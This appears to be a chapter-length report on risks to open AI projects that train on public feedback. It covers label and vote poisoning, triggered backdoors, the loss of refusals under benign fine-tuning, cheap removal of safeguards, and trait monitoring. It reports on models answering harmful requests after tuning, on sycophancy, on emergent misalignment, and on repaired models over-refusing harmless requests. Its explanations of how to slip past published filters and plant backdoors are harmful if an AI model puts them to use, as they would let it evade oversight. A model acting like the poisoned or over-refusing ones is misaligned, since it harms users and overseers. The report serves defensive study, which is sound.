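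Two invented users show why it helps to screen both users and individual examples. Ana labels nine of her ten messages correctly, and Ben lies about eight of his ten. Suppose the filter removes all of a user's examples if the classifier disagrees with more than 50% of their labels, and otherwise removes only the examples where it disagrees. The classifier disagrees with two of Ana's labels, her mistake and a correct label on an unusual message, so the filter removes those two. It disagrees with seven of Ben's, so the filter removes all ten. Screening users alone would have kept Ana's mistake, and screening examples alone would have kept the one lie that the classifier missed.

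The price is three correct labels, one from Ana and two from Ben. Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which gives each label a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

Here f is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets how much the label counts against the user's record. With α at 0.5 and a rule that removes anything scoring below 0.5, the two methods treat Ana and Ben as follows:

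| Labels | f | Hard screening | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: 8 correct | 0.9 | Keep | 0.83, keep |
| Ana: 1 correct, on an unusual message | 0.4 | Remove | 0.61, keep |
| Ana: 1 mistake | 0.1 | Remove | 0.47, remove |
| Ben: 7 lies | 0.1 | Remove | 0.22, remove |
| Ben: 1 lie that the classifier believes | 0.6 | Remove | 0.44, remove |
| Ben: 2 correct | 0.9 | Remove | 0.57, keep |

The soft method makes no errors on these invented numbers, but real users are harder to separate. In SafetyMix, it reduced the error only to 15%. When everyone was helpful, it did no harm, whereas hard screening raised the error from 4% to 5%.

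The researchers also tested the idea on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's visitors. The poor messages were again easier to find when the method took into account the same person's other messages.

Screening raised the error from 21% to 28% when users wrote only subtly unsafe messages, such as insults without swear words, and marked them safe. Screening relies on a classifier that can recognise false labels, but nobody had labelled such messages correctly, so the classifier had little basis for detecting the false labels. Screening only individual examples caught just 12% of the bad ones.

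That can't be the whole explanation, because screening users and examples together caught 63%. But about a third of what it removed came from helpful users, who had supplied all the correctly labelled unsafe messages. Losing those messages may have hurt more than removing the trolls helped. That still doesn't explain why screening whole users raised the error to 38%, since it removed only trolls. None of the methods did better than no screening.

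### Changing a model with votes alone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a more careful attacker who has only an ordinary account. The attacker can choose prompts and vote on replies but can't write the replies, so they look for prompts that sometimes lead the model to state a chosen falsehood. They upvote the false replies, downvote the accurate ones, and wait for the developer to train on the votes.

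The researchers simulated this with two open-weight models of 7 billion parameters, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, and mainly report the results for Zephyr. In the standard experiment, they used KTO to train the model on 2,000 rated replies, 200 from the attacker and 1,800 from a research dataset that stood in for honest users. They didn't filter the data before training.

They first gave the attacker direct access to the data to measure the most that such training could achieve. With 200 false statements inserted and marked as good, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. These figures are an upper limit because an ordinary user can't insert statements directly into the data.

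The attack still worked well in multiple-choice tests when the attacker used only prompts and votes. The model treated an invented animal as real 51% of the time, up from 5%, and 65% of the time when the attacker's prompts also included the question the researchers would later ask. It chose false financial news 80.7% of the time, up from 34%, and chose insecure code over secure code 53% of the time.

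On open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot, the model wrote the insecure code in 60% of its answers. But it did not repeat the false news or describe the invented animal as real, even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 votes. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile votes out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily strengthen something a model already does, such as writing careless code, than teach it a new fact.

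The attack was also weaker with DPO training than with KTO. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but their figures for DPO are far lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers.

A developer who trained on these votes might not notice the damage, because scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. Checking the votes before training looks more promising. The attacker's prompts contained the falsehood they wanted the model to learn, and a reviewer who saw 200 similar prompts about one obscure claim would probably be suspicious. Hillel and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could disguise such prompts.

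### Does honest feedback dilute the poison?

A large majority of honest votes may not protect a model from a few hostile ones. Hillel and colleagues tested this with the false financial news, though with fewer votes than the hundred thousand a large project might collect. With 100 hostile votes and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the falsehood in 73% of multiple-choice questions. They suggest that honest votes don't cancel the attack because most are about other subjects. An attacker who casts only 1% of all votes may still cast every vote about a particular company if nobody else has asked about it.

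Earlier work on pretraining also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents in which a particular string of text, the trigger, came just before gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, a kind of hidden behaviour called a backdoor. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training text. The attack failed with 100 documents, so there seems to be a minimum.

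The researchers found the same pattern when they used supervised fine-tuning to teach the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results from poisoned preferences. For 10% of the training pairs, the researchers used prompts about AI and marked the reply that was negative about AI as preferred. After DPO, the share of negative answers to new prompts about AI rose from 1% to 30% in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and from 1% to 7% in a Qwen model with 7 billion. When the researchers instead used supervised fine-tuning to teach models other hidden behaviours, the attacks succeeded at least 82% of the time with 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned.

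The models had learned the poisoned preference. After training, they gave the negative reply a higher probability than its alternative in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from less than 7%. But DPO rewards only how probable one reply is relative to the other. For example, a model might initially write the negative reply once in a million attempts and the neutral one ten times in a million. Training might change these rates to two and one in a million. The negative reply would then be more probable than the neutral one, but the model would still almost never write it. This may also explain why Hillel and colleagues' attacks worked better in multiple-choice tests, where the falsehood only has to be more probable than one alternative.

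The studies differ in several ways that could account for the conflict:

| Study | What the attacker supplies | Training method | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Whole documents, or requests with harmful answers | Predicting or imitating the text | Gibberish or harmful answers after a trigger |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | Mainly KTO | Choosing or stating a falsehood, or writing insecure code |
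| Wu and colleagues, preference test | Pairs of replies, with one marked as preferred | DPO | Open-ended answers that are negative about AI |

Wu and colleagues' preference test shows that a poisoned preference may barely affect what a model writes, even when the attacker supplies a tenth of the data. They never varied the amount of honest data, so the test doesn't show that honest data dilutes poison. They also ran each experiment only once, so the gap between 30% and 7% could partly be chance.

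Poisoned preferences sometimes have a stronger effect. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on a small model that answers questions about images. With 8% of the comparisons poisoned, the attack remained effective through five passes over the data. The attacker wanted specific answers, which may be easier to teach than a general attitude.

Theory doesn't settle the question either. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out how many false comparisons are enough to make a simple model behave as the attacker wants. For single replies and a reward model, one of their results says that the attacker needs no more than

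$$n \le \frac{\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2 + 2N\lVert\omega\rVert}{0.278}$$

false comparisons, rounded up. N is the number of honest comparisons, ω is a set of reward-model weights that would produce the attacker's chosen behaviour, ‖ω‖ is its overall size, and λ is a penalty on large weights. If ‖ω‖ is 1 and λ is negligible, the limit is about 7.2N, or 72,000 false comparisons against 10,000 honest ones. The limit grows with the amount of honest data, which might seem to support dilution. But it is a number that always suffices, and a real attack may need far fewer.

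Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in response to prompts with the name Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for prompts without the name answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

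One suggested explanation is that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can't separate their effects and tends to link German to the task. The clean data contains the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation for the German. In a similar experiment with 600 poisoned examples about birds, adding clean ones raised the rate of a hidden behaviour from 8.1% to 71.9%. Clean data on unrelated subjects weakened the effect instead.

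Clarke and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, and nobody has shown the same effect with votes. But their work and that of Hillel and colleagues suggest that a project can't rely on the volume of honest feedback to protect its model. Honest feedback on other subjects may leave a falsehood in place, and honest examples of the same task may sharpen a backdoor.

### What openness changes

None of these studies compares an open project with a closed one, so we can only infer the effect of openness. An attacker with the weights could test an attack privately before casting any public votes. Hillel and colleagues' training runs each took less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor, so someone with modest funds could try dozens of versions. These tests would be most accurate for a fully open model, because the attacker would also know the training method and most of the other data.

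Closed models aren't immune to this, since an attacker could practise on a similar open one. Hillel and colleagues found that their prompts also led GPT-5, a closed model, to give the false reply 43% of the time. They couldn't test whether votes on those replies would change the model.

Published filters would help an attacker too. If Ben knew that the limit for disagreement was 50%, he could lie about four messages and label the other six honestly. His labels would stay in the data, including any false ones that the classifier accepted. Attackers can also pass some filters without studying them. Wu and colleagues tried a common filter for unnatural text. Set to flag no more than 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two, because the poisoned text looked more natural than the clean text.

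Projects that accept whole datasets from the public, as OpenChatKit did, take a further risk because contributors write the replies as well as choosing which are good. This is closer to the conditions in which Souly and colleagues' attacks worked. One accepted file could also contain more than 250 poisoned examples.

Anyone can also audit feedback that a project has published. Outsiders could look for groups of accounts that vote alike or for many similar prompts about one subject. If the training code and data are also public, they could remove a suspicious batch, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that auditors should test the full mixture with and without the batch, because training on the batch alone would have revealed nothing in the German experiment.

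Audits like these would work best if each rating carried a code identifying its author, but such a code also makes it easier to work out who wrote a private conversation. An audit can also come too late, since it often starts after the model's release, while the attacker prepares before training. It isn't clear whether openness helps attackers or auditors more.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

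The most thorough defence is to stop using people's votes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) discusses training on scores from software that checks answers by fixed rules, as in Olmo 3's final stage. An attacker then has no preference labels to corrupt. But no rule can check whether advice was kind or an explanation was clear, which may be what a project most wants to learn from the public.

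Developers can also add data from a source they trust. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poison that survives filtering, also found that clean data can weaken an attack, but only if the defender has enough data they can trust. A project that gets all its data from the public has no trusted data, but it could pay for some. The results with BlenderBot 3's paid labels suggest that a small amount may be enough for some purposes.

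A project could also limit how many of an account's votes count on any one subject. With a limit of five, the 100 votes in Hillel and colleagues' test would take 20 accounts. This would stop a casual troll but not someone willing to open 20 accounts. It would also reduce the influence of an honest expert who rates many answers in their own field.

Screening by user could also penalize honest users in the minority, because it treats disagreement with the classifier as a sign of dishonesty, and the classifier has learned mostly from the majority. In the main troll test on SafetyMix, only 54% of the examples that the combined screen removed were bad, even though every helpful user labelled correctly. Some of the good examples it removed came from trolls who had told the truth, but others probably came from helpful users. The risk to minorities is an inference from how the method works, since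 Ju and colleagues didn't examine whether some groups of honest users lost more examples than others.

Suppose a third user, Carla, writes in a dialect whose friendly words the classifier often mistakes for insults. She correctly marks all ten of her messages safe, but the classifier labels six of them unsafe. That exceeds the 50% limit, so hard screening removes everything she wrote, as it did with Ben. The soft method might keep the four messages the classifier labeled correctly, but it would still remove the six that could have helped correct its errors on her dialect. The next classifier would be no better at classifying the dialect and could reject the next speaker in the same way. Ju and colleagues tested only one round of training and say others should study whether errors build up over several.

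A fairer system would treat disagreement as a reason to look more closely. Reviewers who know the dialect could restore Carla's messages, and they would also recognise most of Ben's lies. Some projects can't keep up with the work of careful review, as OpenAssistant's organisers found. A project without enough reviewers could at least publish what it rejects, as they did, so that people like Carla can find out that it discarded their feedback.

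## Does a released model keep its safety training when others tune it?

A model can lose its safety training even when nobody is trying to remove it. Developers train most chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes or violence. People who tune a released model usually want something else, such as better emails or a friendlier tone, but since 2023 researchers have found that training on ordinary, harmless conversations can make a model stop refusing those requests.

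### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests with helpful replies. They gave each model 330 requests that broke the developers' usage policies and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the replies were. The share of replies rated most harmful rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Tuning on Dolly, a similar collection, weakened safety slightly less. The tuned models seemed more likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others, so an average can understate a large loss of safety on one subject.

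Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect on eight newer open-weight models. They made 138 tuned versions from five harmless datasets, most of them with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. Each LoRA version saw only 1,600 examples. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points:

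| Model | Harmful requests answered before tuning | Versions that got at least 10 points worse | Harmful requests answered by those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
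| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights tuned | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 54–84% |
| Qwen3 8B, all weights tuned | 3.1% | 9 of 9 | 41–71% |

The largest Qwen3 model lost less than the smallest, but three sizes from one family can't show how a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would behave.

The damage to safety depended heavily on the kind of data. Alpaca, Dolly and a collection of coding requests caused nearly all of it, while school mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly caused none. For example, the original Llama refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on Alpaca, it began to list the steps, but after the same amount of training on mathematics, it still refused.

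Mathematics data isn't reliably safe, though. Training on it raised OLMo 2's rate of answering harmful requests by 23 to 35 percentage points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on the same mathematics problems, including in Llama 3.1 8B, which had kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' tests. The two studies may differ in how long the models were trained or how the replies were judged.

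Tuning a model on a small set of examples can weaken its safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned all the weights of two models with five passes over 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5 7B.

This training damaged Llama's general ability. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55%. When Guo and colleagues used 5,000 examples, it fell to 28%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. Someone who tuned Llama more carefully would probably do less damage. But Qwen lost most of its refusals while its MMLU score fell by less than five points, so general damage doesn't fully explain the loss of refusals.

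### What changes inside the model

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes for the loss of safety. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might work against its training to be harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as forgetting and tests remedies from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new things without erasing old ones.

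Cao and colleagues examined what exactly a model forgets. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple formula that reads the network's internal activity and scores a request as harmful or harmless. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the tuned versions. They measured how well it separated the two kinds of request:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score of harmful requests} - \text{mean score of harmless requests}}{\text{spread of the scores}}$$

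Dividing the tuned model's d′ by the original's gives the retention, which is 1 if tuning has changed nothing.

The researchers measured retention at two points. At the end of the user's request, it was close to 1 in every version, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. At the last formatting token before the reply, median retention was 0.38 in the versions with weaker refusals and 0.87 in the others.

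To see how it could fall that far, suppose that harmful requests originally score 1 on average, harmless ones score 0, and the spread is 0.1, so d′ is 10. In the versions with weaker refusals, the gap typically shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.3. d′ would then be 0.53/0.13 = 4.1, and the retention 0.41. The gap shrank because the scores of harmful requests moved toward those of harmless ones, which stayed where they were. The scores moved furthest for the requests that a model went on to answer.

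So the tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but this distinction affects their replies less. Cao and colleagues' evidence is only a correlation, since they didn't alter the activity they measured. Guo and colleagues did intervene, copying the activity of the last layer from a safe model into its tuned version at the point where the reply begins. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for words of refusal over words of compliance. They also tried a cruder intervention, making the reply start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one tuned Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

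These results fit a simple explanation. Safety training mostly changes how a reply begins, and almost all the replies in a collection of helpful conversations begin by helping, so training on them makes a model more likely to begin that way whatever the request. This doesn't explain why training on mathematics problems usually did less harm, since their solutions also begin by helping. Perhaps mathematics problems are too unlike ordinary requests for the effect to spread.

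### Does tuning on public feedback have the same effect?

Training a model to imitate replies that users liked closely resembles these experiments, and the data would look more like Alpaca than like mathematics problems. OpenChatKit began with a base model, which had little safety training to lose. A project could lose much more if it starts from a modern chat model, or if it adds safety training in one version and tunes on ordinary chats for the next.

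There is less evidence about DPO and KTO, which train on ratings. Both discourage the model from moving far from its starting point, which might protect its refusals. Cao et al. and Guo et al. tuned their models only by imitation, so their results don't show whether it does. But ratings can also teach the model to refuse less, because some users mark down correct refusals. Feedback tuning also didn't make the smaller test version of BlenderBot 3x any safer.

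Some complaints about refusals are justified. If a user objects that the model refused to explain how to kill a frozen program because of the word "kill", the project would be right to train the model to answer. But *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which studies this kind of training, warns that it can also lead a model to answer harmful requests. A project that corrects many such mistakes should therefore check that the model still refuses them.

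Filtering the feedback offers little protection against this kind of loss. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors can remove openly harmful examples but usually miss those that weaken safety without containing anything toxic. Using a more elaborate filter, Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the network's weights least resembled that of harmful data. After tuning on these, 52.7% of answers were still unsafe, compared with 76.2% after tuning on 100 random examples.

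Testing the tuned model is more dependable than inspecting its data. Every new version has to be tested, because chance strongly affects the result. When Cao and colleagues trained the same model in the same way with different random seeds, the share of harmful requests it answered differed by up to 26 percentage points.

### Restoring refusals, and the price

Researchers have tried to preserve a model's refusals with precautions taken before, during and after tuning. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew harmful answers after training on Alpaca, with and without three precautions. The studies graded replies differently, so the figures are best compared within each row.

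| Precaution | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety training beforehand, 256 examples | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 Alpaca examples | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| Extra safety training beforehand, about 10,000 examples | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 Alpaca examples | 75.4% | 59.6% |
| 250 to 1,000 safety examples mixed into the data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.8% | 19.7–22.1% |
| LoRA instead of tuning all the weights | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 Alpaca examples | 75.4% | 2.4% |
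| LoRA instead of tuning all the weights | Llama 3.1 8B, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 71.2% | 44.8% |

Extra safety training reduced unsafe answers to zero, but it gave little protection once the model was tuned on the Alpaca examples. Mixing in safety examples helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 1,000 examples worked no better than 250, and the model remained far less safe than the original. LoRA worked very well on a small dataset but much less well on a large one. A model trained on feedback in repeated rounds could become less safe in the same way, even if each round is small.

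Repairing the model after tuning worked best. In Guo and colleagues' tests, training on 10 safety examples reduced unsafe answers to zero after tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after tuning on 5,000. This fits the finding that the model still distinguishes harmful requests and only needs to link them to refusals again. It also suggests that a feedback project could tune on feedback first and finish each round with a little safety training.

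The repair can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Guo and colleagues checked for side effects mainly with tests of knowledge and reading comprehension, which are poor at detecting this problem. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured it directly. Training an 8-billion-parameter model only on difficult harmful requests cut the success rate of attacks on one test from 11.5% to 2–3%. But the model then refused 74–84% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, up from 20–22%, and 32–36% of plain harmless requests, up from 4.5%. Users would reasonably complain about these refusals, and a project that trained on their complaints might start to undo the repair.

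### When narrow bad examples have broad effects

The data in these experiments were harmless, but training on bad examples can do a different kind of damage, known as emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues note that Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave broadly, even on subjects unrelated to programming. Guo and colleagues cite follow-up work by Giordani (2025) that may explain why. Safety behaviour seems to depend on a small part of the network's internal structure, which training on one narrow subject can disturb.

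Emergent misalignment from tuning on insecure code is weak evidence about what ordinary feedback does to a model. An insecure-code dataset repeats one fault, while uncurated public feedback mixes good replies with many unrelated faults, such as a wrong date, a flattering remark or a careless line of code. These faults don't all train the model toward the same behavior.

It matters more when the feedback has a consistent bias. For example, Hillel and colleagues' simulated attacker used votes to make a model more likely to write insecure code. It is an open question whether a fault learned from votes would spread to other behavior, as the fault in Betley and colleagues' work did. Williams and colleagues' experiments suggest that it need not, because their manipulative models often scored about the same as the original on public tests.

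### Deliberate removal

Deliberately removing a model's safeguards takes little money, data or time. Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove safeguards, even from models whose developers have tried to prevent it.

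*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have made thousands of derivatives of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Most users of these derivatives may only want an uninhibited chatbot, and the count doesn't show how much harm the derivatives cause. The harm is clearer for image models, because modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

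Safeguards outside the weights are even easier to remove. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, as Together did with its moderation model, but anyone who runs their own copy can leave the filter out.

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts defences against AI risks into four layers, which Zhang (2026) summarises in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*: what developers do in training, what they add when they deploy a model, how they monitor its use, and how well society can withstand failures. The rationale is that no single safeguard has proved sufficient. The owner of a private copy of an open-weight model can avoid the second and third layers entirely, which makes training and society's defences more important. The pace of open models also matters for this reason, and Bengio and colleagues repeat an estimate that open models trail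 the best closed ones by only six months to a year.

### What survives tuning

The models that Cao and colleagues tested kept their ability to distinguish harmful requests after harmless tuning. They suggest that whoever hosts a tuned model could use a probe fitted to the original as a monitor, although an owner who wants harmful answers would not run it. The probe takes little compute because it is applied to the request before the model writes anything. However, it was much weaker on requests from sources that weren't used to fit it. Even in the original models, the probe at the end of the request detected only 27–51% of harmful requests from such sources, and it wrongly flagged 1–6% of harmless requests written to look harmful.

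A safeguard against such an owner has to be in the weights and hard to train away. Researchers have developed tamper-resistant training methods, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The realistic goal is to make removal take a lot of time and resources. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that it takes a few minutes, which suggests that current methods fall well short of that goal.

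Refusal training teaches a model not to use dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. If the developer instead filters the relevant documents out of the training data before training the base model, someone who later strips out the refusals gains much less, because they must also find the missing material and teach it to the model.

Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data has worked for some subjects. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), whose lead author also helped to write Casper and colleagues' review, used it to greatly reduce a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. Their filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrower scientific topic or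 a general tendency such as toxicity. It gives feedback projects little help with flattery or rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any conversation.

Results also depend on how developers do the filtering. Casper and colleagues cite tests by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI in which one version of the filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025.

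OpenAI also tried to estimate the worst that could happen if people tampered with gpt-oss after its release. In Zhang's account of these tests, the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory work relevant to biological risk. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But open-weight models already available from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, and went ahead.

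Tests like these are more informative than checking whether the unmodified model refuses, because they account for what others may do to it. The comparison with rival models is harder to interpret. It fairly measures how much one release adds to the danger, but each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. The total danger could therefore keep growing even if each developer correctly reports adding only a little.

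### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot faced a similar decision in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to TechInformed, British and American government testers had found that the safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. For the new model, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights.

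*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. The released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. The cuts therefore prevented 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth.

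The rest of the gain probably came from the model's general skill at programming. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on one test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. A model that can repair software can often find ways to break it too. Casper and colleagues had listed this as an unsolved problem, since attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge. Most users would lose little if a developer left a field like virology out of a model, but few people would want a coding model that knew nothing about security flaws.

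The 81% is also a score for the model as released, so it doesn't show how much training on the missing material would recover the other 9.5 points. People looking for a capable hacking model could instead choose DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% according to Moonshot.

### Closed models that customers can tune

Some critics object that this evidence is of little use for judging openness, because closed models have the same weakness whenever customers can tune them. Qi and colleagues weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, using only OpenAI's public tuning service. Harmful data and harmless data each had this effect. In a policy brief on the same research, Stanford HAI (2024) concluded that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Gomes goes further, arguing that restricting the release of weights "leaves the more fundamental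 vulnerability untouched".

The objection is right that tuning on harmless data does the same kind of damage to safety training whoever holds the weights. A company that tunes a closed model on its customers' chats should test for this damage, just as an open project should.

Unlike a company that releases its model, a company with a tuning service can inspect the customer's data, add safety examples that the customer can't remove, test the result, filter its output and withdraw it. None of these steps is reliable. In 2023, OpenAI's service accepted 100 openly harmful examples from Qi and colleagues. The researchers also built a model that looked nearly safe, giving the most harmful kind of answer to only 4.2% of test requests, but the rate rose to 63.3% when the requests contained a hidden trigger. Still, the host can improve its checks, and a customer who got past the old ones must then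 get past the new ones.

The developer of an open-weight model can do most of these things only before release. After that, tuning software can add safety examples by default, but the person running it can turn this off. Someone who tunes the model carefully can still test for lost refusals and restore them with a few dozen examples. But the original developer can't require anyone to do so, and may never learn that a tuned version exists.

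## What can outside researchers learn from released weights and data?

Anyone who can download a model can study it as well as change it, but how much they can learn depends on what else the developer has published. A researcher with only API access can send prompts and read the replies. With the weights, they can also see what happens inside the network as it replies, and with the training data and checkpoints, they can see how it came to reply that way.

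| Research task | API | API with a tuning service | Weights | Weights, training data and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a test on an unchanged model | Only while the company keeps that version running | Only while the company keeps that version running | Yes | Yes, including on earlier versions |
| Read the model's internal activity | No | No | Yes | Yes, at each saved stage of training |
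| Retrain with one thing changed | No | Partly: the researcher picks the examples and the company controls the rest | Partly: the researcher can only train the finished model further | Yes, if the researcher can afford the computing |
| Trace a behaviour to training examples | No | Only to examples the researcher supplied | Only to examples the researcher added | Yes |

A company can change the model behind an API, or the filters around it, without telling anyone. If two researchers get different results, outsiders can't tell whether one of them made a mistake or the system changed. With downloaded weights, both can test the same model. Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek R1 as an example of a release that let outsiders do safety research on a model near the frontier.

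Few universities could afford to retrain a base model, but repeating a later stage such as preference training is much cheaper. Without retraining the base model, researchers can still estimate which of its training data led to a behaviour. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the fully open Olmo models, describes one attempt. Matlin and Chakraborty wanted to know where Olmo gets its ability to interpret people's beliefs and emotions. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document shaped the answer to a test question.

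### Finding a trait in a model's activity

As a model reads or writes, each layer of the network produces thousands of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activity. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which locate a character trait such as sycophancy in that activity. The method needs the weights but not the original training data. Researchers collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't, average the activity over each group, and subtract:

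$$v = \frac{\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}\rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{score} = h \cdot v$$

Here h̄₊ is the average activity with the trait, h̄₋ is the average without it, and v is the difference between them, scaled to a length of 1. To score a new reply with activity h, the software multiplies each number in h by the matching number in v and adds up the results.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. Flattering replies average (5, 2) and plain ones (1, 2), so the difference is (4, 0) and v is (1, 0). A new reply with activity (4, 7) scores 4, which is closer to the flattering average of 5 than to the plain average of 1. The 7 has no effect because the second number doesn't distinguish the two groups.

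Researchers test whether a direction influences the trait by adding it to the model's internal activity during writing and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses this test to choose which layer to read, then tracks seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, at every checkpoint of a tuning run.

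Researchers can also use these scores to flag risky data before training, by running each training conversation through the model and measuring how far it shifts the model's activity along the trait's direction. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), conversations written in the voice of an evil character shifted the activity further in the "evil" direction than conversations containing bad advice did. Models tuned on the evil-character conversations also showed more of the trait. A feedback project could score incoming chats for sycophancy and hold back the highest-scoring ones for review.

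The scores can be hard to interpret, though. Yang and colleagues used Olmo 3 to score open training datasets for sycophancy. In one set of summarising tasks, 16.1% of examples scored in the top 2.5% overall, compared with 0.5% in a set of everyday conversations. Few people would expect training on summaries to make a model more sycophantic. It may do so in a way that's hard to see, or the direction may also respond to something harmless, such as staying close to the user's text. High-scoring examples are therefore worth reading before anyone decides to delete them.

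A thorough audit also takes a lot of computing. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the full test of one trait takes about 13 hours on a graphics processor. A screen that needs less computing measures only how strongly the model shows the trait without interference. It gave the same classification as the full test for 49 of 53 traits in one model and 46 of 52 in another.

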